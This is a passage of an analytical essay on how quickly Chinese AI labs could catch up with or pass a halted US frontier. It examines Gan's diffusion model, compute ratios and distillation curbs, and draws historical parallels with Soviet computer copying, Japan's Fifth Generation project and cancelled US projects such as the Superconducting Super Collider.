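Gan also expresses the threshold as a share of the leader's compute. At full speed, the leader in his scenario spends half its compute on making models more capable. It would keep its lead indefinitely with as little as 0.86%, but at 0.5% the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's milder rule leaves 5% for this work, well above the threshold, although the time a follower would need to catch up still falls as low as 4.5 months. The threshold is so low partly because Gan uses a low figure for the follower's own research.

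### The pace after drawing level

In Gan's full scenario, compute grows and AI contributes to research. The scenario begins at a future date when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from start to end at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts.

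In this scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. That is lower than the one-fifth in the simple example because the leader has been accelerating, so to stay six months behind, a follower only has to match the slower pace the leader had six months earlier.

The 13% is the follower's speed relative to a leader that had kept going and kept adding chips. The share is higher relative to the leader's speed when it halted, because the follower's research capacity doubles every year in the model. When the follower catches up after 12 months, it is moving at about a quarter of that speed.

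Under Gan's equation, if the leader never restarts, the follower reaches the leader's old speed about two and a half years after the halt and gets to the end of the scenario after four years. Without the halt, the leader would have got there in 18 months. The follower catches up with the halted leader within a year, but the most advanced systems still arrive two and a half years later than they would have.

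A leader could also lose the frontier and regain it. Gan considers a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes it, but the leader restarts with three more years' worth of chips and finishes first, in month 39.6. This works only if the follower can't do anything decisive while it is ahead.

### Where the 12 months come from

The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time as inputs and calculated what mix of diffusion and the follower's own research would produce them. In the full scenario, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because Gan inferred this share from the forecasts rather than measuring it, the share is only as reliable as the one-year estimate and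 can't be used to support that estimate.

The result is also sensitive to the lag. The table keeps the 12-month catch-up time and changes only the lag, using the simple formula.

| Lag before the halt | Share of progress from diffusion | Pace after drawing level, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 6% |
| 6 months | 80% | 20% |
| 7 months | 70% | 30% |
| 8 months | 58% | 42% |
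| 9 months | 45% | 55% |

Epoch AI puts China's long-run average lag at seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates about nine after allowing for unreleased American models. Raising the assumed lag from six months to nine nearly triples the estimated pace the follower can sustain. However, someone who thinks China is nine months behind would probably also expect it to need more than a year to catch up, which would raise the diffusion share again.

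Diffusion might also fade differently than Gan assumes. Suppose followers reproduce each advance about six months after it appears. Rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models in roughly that time, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents of new American models arrive four to six months later. After a halt, followers would still have six months of American advances to copy. They would continue at full speed until they drew level, after six months instead of 12, and then drop suddenly to the pace of their own research. The lag data fit this pattern and Gan's equally well. In both, the follower slows down once it has nothing left to copy.

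### What more compute would change

Gan also tested followers that are equally far behind but rely less on the leader. He assumes research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the chips give twice the speed. The last column, calculated from this rule, shows how many times more compute the leader would need for each row to be true.

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Leader's compute advantage |
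|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 months | 58 to 1 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 14 to 1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 6 to 1 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months | 1 to 1 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. This is less than its lag because the follower has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress. The follower would then continue at the leader's full pace.

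The main scenario looks too pessimistic about Chinese research. It corresponds to a US compute advantage of 58 to 1, while published comparisons between American and Chinese labs range from 3.5 to 1 to 16 to 1. At 16 to 1, under the square-root rule, a Chinese lab's own research would move at 25% of the leader's pace, and the lab would catch up in a little over nine months. At 3.5 to 1, it would move at 53% of the leader's pace and catch up in about seven months.

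Chinese labs might still be as slow as in Gan's scenario if immature software, weaker data or fewer people with experience of large training runs meant they got much less out of each chip. Those handicaps would have to be equivalent to dividing their compute by a further factor of nearly four at the 16-to-1 ratio, and about 17 at the lower ratio.

Parrack arrives at a similar conversion. He estimates that a leading US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. He expects diminishing returns because research is hard to split into parallel parts. A lab can run ten experiments at once, but it often needs the result of one before it can design the next.

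Neither author measured the strength of this effect, and a follower's speed depends heavily on it. If speed rose with compute to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a follower with a 16-to-1 compute disadvantage would move at 14% of the leader's pace, almost exactly the figure in Gan's scenario. A follower with a 3.5-to-1 disadvantage would move at 42%.

Second-tier American developers belong near the bottom of the table. Meta was about three months behind in September 2026. Under Gan's formula, a follower that close would catch up in about two and a half months if it had the leader's research compute, and it would not slow down afterwards. This is a best case, because xAI's stall showed that chips alone are not enough.

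### What halving US research compute would cost

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The measured lag is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens the lag by about 6.5 months.

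The evidence behind the 6.5 months is thin. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's outputs. ChinaTalk's writer suspects the full benefit of following is larger, partly because a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training tasks and datasets for perhaps a tenth of the price. He concludes China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these benefits.

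A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies 3.25 months of lead per doubling. Halving US research compute would therefore shorten the leaders' advantage by about 3.25 months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by about 6.5.

Cutting research from half of a lab's compute to the 5% in the AI Futures Project's milder rule is a tenfold reduction and would set the lab back almost 11 months. That is more than the current lead, but the US labs would not necessarily fall behind. If labs in both countries now spend similar shares of their compute on research, a 16-to-1 US advantage would shrink to 1.6 to 1, a lead of about two months. Distillation could help a follower narrow that lead, but not pass the models it was copying. If the true ratio is 3.5 to 1, however, the same cut would leave each US lab with about a third of its rival's research compute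 and put it about five months behind.

Other sources estimate that each doubling of compute is worth more months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. A report that IFP published in August 2026 puts the compute advantage at about 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add seven months. The combined lead of 15 months implies about 4.5 months per doubling. Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to these estimates, but Anthropic is campaigning for both measures.

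These conversions treat a cut in compute as a one-time loss of position. Under the square-root rule, the cut lowers a lab's speed instead, so a lab that halves its research compute moves at 71% of its old pace for as long as the cut lasts. It loses 3.25 months of progress in the first 11 months and keeps losing ground after that. The two methods therefore give similar losses for a cut that lasts about a year, but the square-root rule gives a much larger loss for a longer one.

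Gan's and IFP's models also differ on what a follower would do after catching up. In Gan's model, a follower's own research is slower than the leader's at every date. In IFP's, a Chinese lab is behind because it has less compute, but its capability would rise at the leaders' old pace if its compute grew as fast as theirs had. In that case, it would reach the halted frontier unaided after 13 months and continue at the same pace, which is the strong form of carrying the frontier forward.

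A Chinese lab probably couldn't advance the frontier at its old pace if the leading US labs slowed. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months. If training compute grew equally fast, IFP's conversion would give 3.25 months of progress every seven months, or just under half the old pace. The rest must have come from better methods and data, which a follower without a leader would have to find for itself. Chinese labs would also struggle to double their compute every seven months, because Huawei can only increase its output slowly.

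### Whether labs with few chips innovate more

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether scarcity makes researchers more inventive, in which case compute ratios would understate what followers can do. A lab short of compute has good reason to look for efficient methods, and it can take risks on unusual ones because it loses less when a training run fails. DeepSeek developed several influential techniques, including one that reduces the memory a model needs to run.

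The essay nevertheless concludes that labs with more compute probably innovate faster. Researchers need many chips to find out whether an idea still works in a large model. Some ideas also bring larger gains at larger scale. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed most of the important advances, including reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer design.

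Copying a leader's techniques or training on its outputs, known as distillation, mainly helps a lab catch up, as Epoch AI also notes. In DeepSeek's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The essay roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab get several times as much from its compute, which would be too little to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

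Chinese labs do their own research as well as copying others. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. These research programmes could continue without a leader, though at a smaller scale.

### How followers might adapt

If the leaders stopped, followers could also move people and chips from copying to original research. Copying is the most efficient way to improve while someone else is ahead, so a sensible follower does a lot of it. Gan's model doesn't allow for this shift, so it may understate what followers would achieve.

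ByteDance has already tried to reduce its dependence on other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude would at best narrow the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made a similar point in 2024, warning that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. The Information gave a different reason for ByteDance's ban, that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House.

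But some of what looks like followers' own research today also depends on the leaders. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation uses American computers to produce training data, which frees Chinese developers' chips for other work. One developer's gains then spread to others that train on its models. Once followers had nothing left to distil, they would have to generate that data themselves on chips they now use for experiments, so their own research could slow down when they needed it most.

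### Theft after a halt

After a halt, followers could keep copying the leaders by distilling their released models until there was nothing more to learn from them. They would have to steal any better models the leaders had kept internal.

Parrack warns that stolen model weights or research secrets could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. In Gan's model, stealing the leader's best AI model would immediately close the gap. The follower would catch up months earlier, but its own research would be no faster.

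Stolen training code, data and records of failed experiments would also make the follower's own research more productive, but this effect would fade as the follower moved beyond what the leaders had tried.

If the leading labs slowed without halting, a follower that could steal each new model would stay almost level with them, and would take the lead as soon as its own research added any improvement. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could increase the American lead if the labs used the time to improve their security, since a lab that races ahead with poor security may have its most capable systems stolen.

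### When AI does more of the research

Gan assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of his scenario, and that a follower gets as much research help from AI as the leader does once it reaches the same capability.

A Chinese lab would not be able to run as many AI researchers as the leading US labs. Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to benefit more from AI researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. China's large supply of human researchers would also matter less. If AI did nearly all the work, the returns to extra chips might be higher than the square-root rule implies, and a Chinese lab would then move at a smaller fraction of the leaders' pace.

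After a halt, though, the leaders' chips no longer do this work. If AI has made each chip productive enough, a follower with far less compute than the leaders can still exceed the speed they had when they stopped. This is the main reason the follower in Gan's scenario eventually reaches the leaders' old speed. The faster AI improves research, the less time a halt gains once a follower has caught up.

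### Early evidence from the curbs of late 2026

Two changes in 2026 partly test these ideas. US labs made distillation harder, which reduces diffusion, and the US government restricted the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which mainly reduces their own research. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

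Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These are the companies' own figures, and the protection has gaps. When a model writes software, for example, the customer still sees its code and actions, and a follower can train on those.

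The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. The rule on rented chips could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

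In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on distillation and limits on compute affect different stages of development. Less distillation soon slows the updates between major releases, because developers use the leaders' outputs mostly in the later stages of training. Less compute has a larger effect on the next generation, which needs a long pre-training run. If he is right, followers first lose the diffusion that helps them refine existing models, and their ability to build new ones depends mostly on chips.

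These delays don't show how much of Chinese progress comes from diffusion. The two measures took effect within months of each other, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's design. The lag in 2027 will be better evidence, but it may not be conclusive either. In the simple version of Gan's model, if diffusion fell by half while the leaders kept going, a follower that had relied on it for 80% of its progress would go from six months behind to just over nine within a year. A follower that had relied on it for 40% would be eight months behind. Current measurements of the lag are too imprecise to distinguish these results.

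## Soviet computer copying and Japan's Fifth Generation project

A follower can copy the leader's technology or try to leap past it with a different one. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers, and its first copies came out six to eight years after the originals. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to leap past American computing. The project produced working machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. The Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also copied IBM's design, well enough to take customers from IBM. They succeeded where the Soviet Union failed largely because they could manufacture good chips, which Chinese AI developers cannot yet get at home.

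### How the Soviet Union fell behind

The Soviet Union was close to the frontier when computing began. Its MESM computer began operating in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first machine of the same type. The Soviet Union was also the third country to put a computer into serial production, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979).

The Soviet Union then fell behind while building its own designs. American manufacturers had replaced vacuum tubes with transistors by the early 1960s, but the M-20, the most important Soviet computer of the time, got a transistor version only in late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two versions combined in 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

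The best Soviet design was the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. But Goodman rates it well below the CDC 6600, an American machine of 1963–64, and says slow memory and poor storage devices held it back further. He thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers if it had pressed for them, so the early gap partly reflects a choice of priorities.

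Software was an even bigger problem. Soviet computers were incompatible with one another, and most users had to write their own programs. In 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that the country's stock of software was about where America's had been in 1960. IBM had solved the compatibility problem for its own customers with the System/360, which it announced in 1964. The small and large computers in this family could all run the same programs.

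### The decision to follow IBM

In January 1967 a commission led by Dorodnitsyn recommended that a new Soviet family of computers use IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on. The main account of the decision is the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who wrote it, was the family's chief designer from 1977 to 1990 and defends the choice.

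The decision may have been older. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision about ten years earlier, which would be soon after IBM's announcement. In December 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European allies signed an agreement to build the computers together. They called the series the Unified System (ES EVM in Russian), but it is better known as Ryad, meaning "row".

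The last serious dispute, in 1969, was about whom to copy. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Soviet Ural computers, wanted to switch to the architecture of two European machines, ICL's System 4 and the Siemens 4004. The Soviet Union already had some of these machines, and their makers were willing to help. His opponents replied that IBM's computers had better software and that much of the work was already done. The Soviet Union chose IBM's architecture, which it had to copy without IBM's help, and Rameev left the project.

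The Soviet Union kept some of its own designs. Factories continued to make the BESM-6 until 1983, and Lebedev's institute went on to develop the Elbrus supercomputers. Even these designs borrowed from abroad. Goodman notes that the BESM-6 shared many features with Britain's Atlas and that the first Elbrus seems to follow an American Burroughs machine.

### What the engineers had to copy

Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman described it more cautiously as functional duplication. Ryad computers ran the same instructions as IBM's, but their designers had to work out most of the hardware themselves.

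The instruction set was easy to copy because IBM published it and patents did not cover it. The Soviet designers also had to adopt IBM's eight-bit byte, the unit in which its computers stored text, whereas the BESM-6 used six bits and the Minsk-32 seven. The change had a benefit, as Soviet researchers found that programs for the System/360 took up between a third and two thirds less memory than similar programs for the BESM-6.

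The *microcode* came next. It breaks each instruction into the small steps that the circuits perform. IBM had written its microcode for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that engineers tried to use IBM's microcode directly in the first model, the ES-1020, and that this may explain the model's early failures. The engineers eventually had to write their own.

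Soviet industry copied the chips from a standard series made by the American company Texas Instruments. The first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but production problems forced the engineers to add an extra transistor. The CIA judged that the factories' methods were five to seven years behind those in the United States.

A Polish computer shows how much the chips mattered. Poland's ES-1032, completed in 1974, had the same architecture as the Soviet models but used the original Texas Instruments chip series. Its processor, memory and data channels fit in one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. The Soviet ES-1033 came out two years later and used nearly twice as much power, but was only about a tenth faster. Przhijalkovskiy complains that Soviet officials missed the lesson and kept arguing more about architecture than about chips. They could not have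 followed Poland's example anyway, because military rules banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent.

Relying on published work also misled Soviet designers. The ES-1050, the largest early Soviet model, had circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers usually used four at most for similar circuits. Western engineers had written at length about the advantages of many layers. The CIA thought the Soviet designers might not have noticed that American engineers lost enthusiasm once factories found such boards hard to make. Some ES-1050s stood idle or barely worked for long periods after installation.

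### Why free software still took years

IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for the System/360. The Soviet bloc could get most of these programs almost free, because it had legally bought some IBM computers, which came with software and membership in IBM's user group, and because the documentation was widely available.

Getting the programs to work took much longer. Goodman and the CIA both conclude that adapting IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's memory and devices, took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Small differences in hardware caused many faults. Young programmers also disliked the work, which was mostly translating other people's code.

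Models whose hardware followed IBM's more faithfully needed less adaptation. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to run on the ES-1020.

Customers then had trouble using the machines they received. The planners judged computer factories mainly by how many processors they made, so the factories neglected printers, disks and repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, while an American supplier would do it within days. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning kept overheating, and the institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the planned 15.

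### The lag behind IBM

No Ryad computer exactly matched an IBM model, but the two lines can be roughly paired using the CIA's comparisons. The table gives the year each IBM machine or feature first reached customers and the year its Ryad counterpart was ready. The Ryad dates are Przhijalkovskiy's completion dates, except in the last row, which uses a CIA estimate.

| IBM machine or feature | Year | Ryad counterpart | Year | Lag |
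|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 Model 30 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1971 | 6 years |
| System/360 Model 40 | 1965 | ES-1030 | 1972 | 7 years |
| System/360 Model 50 | 1965 | ES-1040 (East Germany) | 1973 | 8 years |
| System/360 Model 65 | 1965 | ES-1050 | 1973 | 8 years |
| First System/370 models | 1971 | ES-1035 and ES-1060 | 1977 | 6 years |
| Virtual memory on the System/370 | 1972 | ES-1055 (East Germany) | About 1980 | 8 years |

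By these dates, the lag did not grow between the first series and the second. But a completed design still had to be produced in quantity. The CIA's undated memorandum *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* put the first series at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away.

The lag was probably shorter before Ryad. Goodman considers IBM's 1400 series the real model for the Soviet Ural-10 family. The 1400 series sold in quantity from 1960–61, and the Ural-10 family dates from 1965, four or five years later. But Ryad was a much more ambitious project, and the Ural family sold no more than about 1,000 machines.

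The lag seems to have grown in the 1980s. In 1980 the CIA estimated that it had been about seven years in the mid-1970s, and predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would still be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The prediction exaggerates the change because it covers machines in use, while the seven-year estimate covers new products. Still, Soviet factories sold the ES-1061, an improved version of their 1977 design, until 1988. According to a later part of the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history, by 1984 the largest computers from IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi already used a type of densely packed custom chip that Soviet industry was only planning to make.

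### Whether copying was a mistake

Critics of the decision say the Soviet leadership ignored good proposals from its own scientists and ensured that the country would always be behind. A country that copies has to wait for the leading country's next design, and Goodman thought Soviet planners had few ideas about what to build until they saw what America had done.

Przhijalkovskiy replies that the Soviet Union badly needed software and that IBM's architecture had become the world standard. By 1979, Ryad machines made up 72% of Soviet computers. He adds that Fujitsu and Hitachi also adopted IBM's architecture several years later, and that nobody calls their decision a national disaster.

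The evidence supports him on the choice of architecture. The Soviet Union was already behind when it used its own designs, and the same weak chips, disks and memory would have slowed any new design. His argument is less convincing about the longer term. Ryad involved about 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers, and some of them might have learned more by developing something new. Compatibility also tied later models to IBM. As IBM moved parts of its operating systems into secret microcode, the CIA expected the Soviet bloc to turn to espionage to keep up.

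### Fujitsu and Hitachi

Goodman calls the Japanese the most successful makers of IBM-compatible computers. Customers could switch from IBM without rewriting their programs, so a Japanese manufacturer only had to offer a faster or cheaper computer. Soviet factories had little reason to compete this way, because planners assigned them customers.

Fujitsu also had help from Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360, who left IBM in 1970 and started his own company. Fujitsu invested in it and manufactured its first computer, the 470V/6, which went on sale in 1975 and was faster than IBM's best comparable model. By 1979 Fujitsu was selling more computers in Japan than IBM was.

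Japan's government had supported the industry with subsidies and import protection, but the companies also had excellent factories and made their own advanced chips, which let them build better hardware around a borrowed architecture.

Copying led to legal trouble. In 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets, and Hitachi later pleaded guilty. Fujitsu had to pay IBM more than $800 million in a software dispute that arbitrators largely settled in 1988. IBM continued to decide how the architecture would develop.

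Fujitsu and Hitachi did reach the frontier in supercomputing. A Fujitsu supercomputer became the fastest in the world in 1993, and a Hitachi machine took first place in 1996. These machines did not have to run IBM's programs, so their designers were free to depart from IBM's architecture. Copying IBM had not prevented either company from doing original work, and the profits and manufacturing experience it brought probably helped.

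### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted the country to stop following IBM. In 1982 it launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build computers that could reason, understand language and draw on large stores of knowledge. These would be the fifth generation of computers, after four that had progressed from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips.

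The Fifth Generation project bet on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than carrying out steps the programmer has listed. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, that Ben is Carla's parent and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Anna is Carla's grandparent. Researchers in France and Britain had developed the approach in the 1970s, so the project was not copying American industry.

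Its second bet was on *parallel computing*. A difficult question may require a computer to try many chains of rules, and the project's leaders hoped to divide these among hundreds of processors designed for logical deduction.

The Fifth Generation project was small for an attempt to replace the computer industry's basic technology. Japan's government spent a little more than ¥50 billion on it over ten years, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Goodman says IBM was spending $1.4 billion a year on research and development in the late 1970s, so the project's ten-year total was less than a third of what IBM spent in one year.

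The Fifth Generation project built most of the machines it had planned. Engineers started with a workstation for running logic programs, then linked 64 processors together, and finally produced five kinds of parallel machine. The largest, built by Fujitsu, had 512 processors. The researchers also developed an operating system and a programming language, KL1. One of their programs settled several open problems in algebra.

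The Fifth Generation machines had almost no commercial use. Mass-produced processors improved so quickly that, by the time the machines were ready, ordinary workstations could run logic programs about as fast for much less money. Intel and its competitors could spread the cost of each new chip over millions of customers, while the project supplied only a few researchers. After the project ended, some of these researchers wrote software that let KL1 programs run on ordinary computers, which removed the main reason to have the special hardware.

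Logic programming was also a poor route to general AI. People had to write down the facts and rules by hand, and everyday knowledge turned out to contain far too many facts, rules and exceptions for that. The advances that led to today's models came from systems that learn from data. A better-funded project might have built faster machines, but they would still have been unsuited to developing general AI.

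### The programmes Japan provoked

Other countries reacted to Japan's Fifth Generation project long before anyone could judge its results. Japan presented its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Within two years, American computer and chip companies had formed a joint research organisation in Texas, and the Pentagon's research agency had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. The European Community and Sweden also responded.

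The American initiative alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that helped provoke it. It funded useful computing research, but it did not produce the machine intelligence it aimed for either.

The episode suggests that American labs that had slowed might speed up again as soon as a rival announced an ambitious plan, even one unlikely to succeed. This would make a follower less likely to gain a lasting lead, but it would make a slowdown easier to end by mistake.

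### The three strategies compared

| | How much came from the leader | Manufacturing base | Whether it set the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Ryad | The architecture and most of the software | Weak, with chipmaking five to seven years behind | No |
| Fujitsu and Hitachi | The architecture, but much less of the hardware | About as good as IBM's | At times in speed, but not in architecture |
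| Fifth Generation | Little, since it relied on its own research and European ideas | Strong, but it made very few machines | Only in parallel logic programming |

The Soviet Union and Japanese companies both copied a great deal from IBM, but only the Japanese companies built faster machines. A follower's dependence on the leader's ideas therefore doesn't by itself predict whether it will stall. The Fifth Generation project shows that a follower with a good manufacturing base can still stall if it chooses the wrong method.

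### What the comparison suggests about China

As companies, today's Chinese AI developers are much more like Fujitsu than like a Soviet ministry. They compete for customers, can change direction quickly and have strong reasons to make products that work. They also publish many of their methods and release model weights, so a good idea at one developer soon reaches the others. Secrecy made it difficult for ideas to spread this way even within the Soviet Union.

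Their chip supply is closer to the Soviet case. Huawei is likely to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The CIA found a larger gap in Soviet chipmaking, but AI is also advancing faster than mainframes did. Beijing's decision to hold back imports of Nvidia's H200 resembles the Soviet ban on foreign components. Both policies protected a domestic chip industry but hurt the people who needed good chips immediately.

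China has gotten around its chip shortage far more than the Soviet Union could, by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. On Nvidia chips, Chinese developers can use the same free software as everyone else without changing it. On Huawei's chips, they face something like the Ryad programmers' problem, as DeepSeek found when it could not complete a training run on them. If American restrictions forced China to rely on its own chips, the Soviet comparison would fit better.

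A Chinese developer can also train on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of that model's ability directly. Soviet engineers had no equivalent in the 1970s, and owning an IBM computer did little to help Soviet factories make better chips. Copying from a model's answers keeps followers closer to the leader than Ryad ever was to IBM, but the leader can restrict it. American labs now hide their models' reasoning, much as IBM hid parts of its operating systems in microcode.

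Some Chinese developers may try to overtake the leading AI labs, and ByteDance's ban on distillation suggests an interest in developing its own approach. Building on methods that already work would be less risky than what Japan attempted. A completely different approach would have to beat methods that many companies are improving at once. If the leading labs halted, those methods would improve more slowly, and an alternative would have more time to succeed.

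IBM and the American chipmakers kept improving their products, so none of these followers faced a leader that had stopped. East Germany's ES-1040 gives a small hint of what might have happened if one had. Completed in 1973, it was somewhat faster than the 1965 IBM model it most resembled, and it combined features that no single System/360 model had. Its engineers had newer chips than IBM had had eight years earlier. If IBM had stopped in 1965, even this copying programme would have passed it, though only after most of a decade.

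## What happened abroad after the United States cancelled large projects

The Soviet and Japanese computer makers were trying to catch up with companies that kept advancing. The closest parallels to a leader that stops are large technical projects that the US government cancelled. In the five cases below, foreign programmes already well advanced usually continued, but only the breeder reactors reached the size the Americans had planned. Most of the cases differ from AI in ways that slowed the foreign programmes, so they are weak evidence that nobody would carry AI forward.

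### The Superconducting Super Collider and CERN

A particle collider smashes beams of particles together, and higher energies can create heavier particles. In 1993 the world's most powerful collider was the Tevatron, near Chicago, which reached about 2 trillion electronvolts (TeV). The United States was building a much larger one in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with an 87-kilometre ring and a planned energy of 40 TeV. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $12 billion.

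CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, already had a rival project, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Physicists first proposed it in 1984, according to The Debrief. According to Canelli (2026), *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, the design was technically mature before the SSC was cancelled, and CERN officially approved it 14 months after the cancellation. CERN had to reduce its permanent staff by about 800 to afford the machine. The United States, which no longer had a project of its own, contributed around half a billion dollars.

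The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and in 2012 found the Higgs boson, the main particle that it and the SSC were designed to look for. The SSC's former director, Roy Schwitters, thinks the SSC would have found it ten years earlier. He may be too optimistic, since the project was already over budget.

The LHC's highest energy so far is 13.6 TeV, about a third of the 40 TeV planned for the SSC. A proton ring's maximum energy is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the strength of its magnets. CERN saved money by reusing a 27-kilometre tunnel, less than a third as long as the SSC's. The LHC's magnets were about a quarter stronger (8.3 tesla, compared with 6.6), which made up for only a little of the difference. To reach 40 TeV in the same tunnel, CERN would have needed magnets of about 24 tesla, which nobody could build. CERN compensated in part by designing the LHC for ten times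 as many collisions as the SSC, because more collisions make rare particles easier to find.

No collider above 40 TeV is close to construction. In May 2026 CERN's member states adopted a strategy that calls for a 91-kilometre ring, the Future Circular Collider. It would first collide electrons with positrons and later switch to protons at about 85 TeV, using 14-tesla magnets, according to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025). *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) gives 2074 as the projected start of the proton stage, or 2055 at the earliest if CERN skipped the electron stage. Those dates are 81 and 62 years after the SSC was cancelled.

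Even the later date may slip. CERN expects a decision in 2028 on whether to build the ring, according to its *future circular collider* page. The first stage would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, of which CERN still has to find 4 billion, according to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*. The proton stage would cost another 18.9 billion, and *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) notes that its readiness depends on magnets that engineers still have to develop. China's proposed 100-kilometre collider might have been an alternative, but China has put off a decision on it until 2030.

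CERN carried the frontier of particle physics forward, but later and less far than the United States had planned to. Its Large Hadron Collider passed the Tevatron's energy in 2009, 16 years after the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, and later reached about seven times the Tevatron's energy.

### Supersonic airliners

Boeing designed its supersonic airliner, the 2707, to carry at least 250 passengers at almost three times the speed of sound. Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, partly because of doubts about its economics and complaints about sonic booms.

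The Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde were already flying, having made their first flights in December 1968 and March 1969. The American programme was partly a response to Concorde, so the United States was the follower in this case.

Both foreign aircraft were smaller and slower than Boeing's design. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. It entered service in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Soviet designers began work in 1979 on a successor for about 300 passengers, the Tu-244, but the project ended in 1993 without a finished aircraft. No airline has flown supersonically since Concorde. The next to do so may use the Overture, which the American start-up Boom hopes to have in service around 2029.

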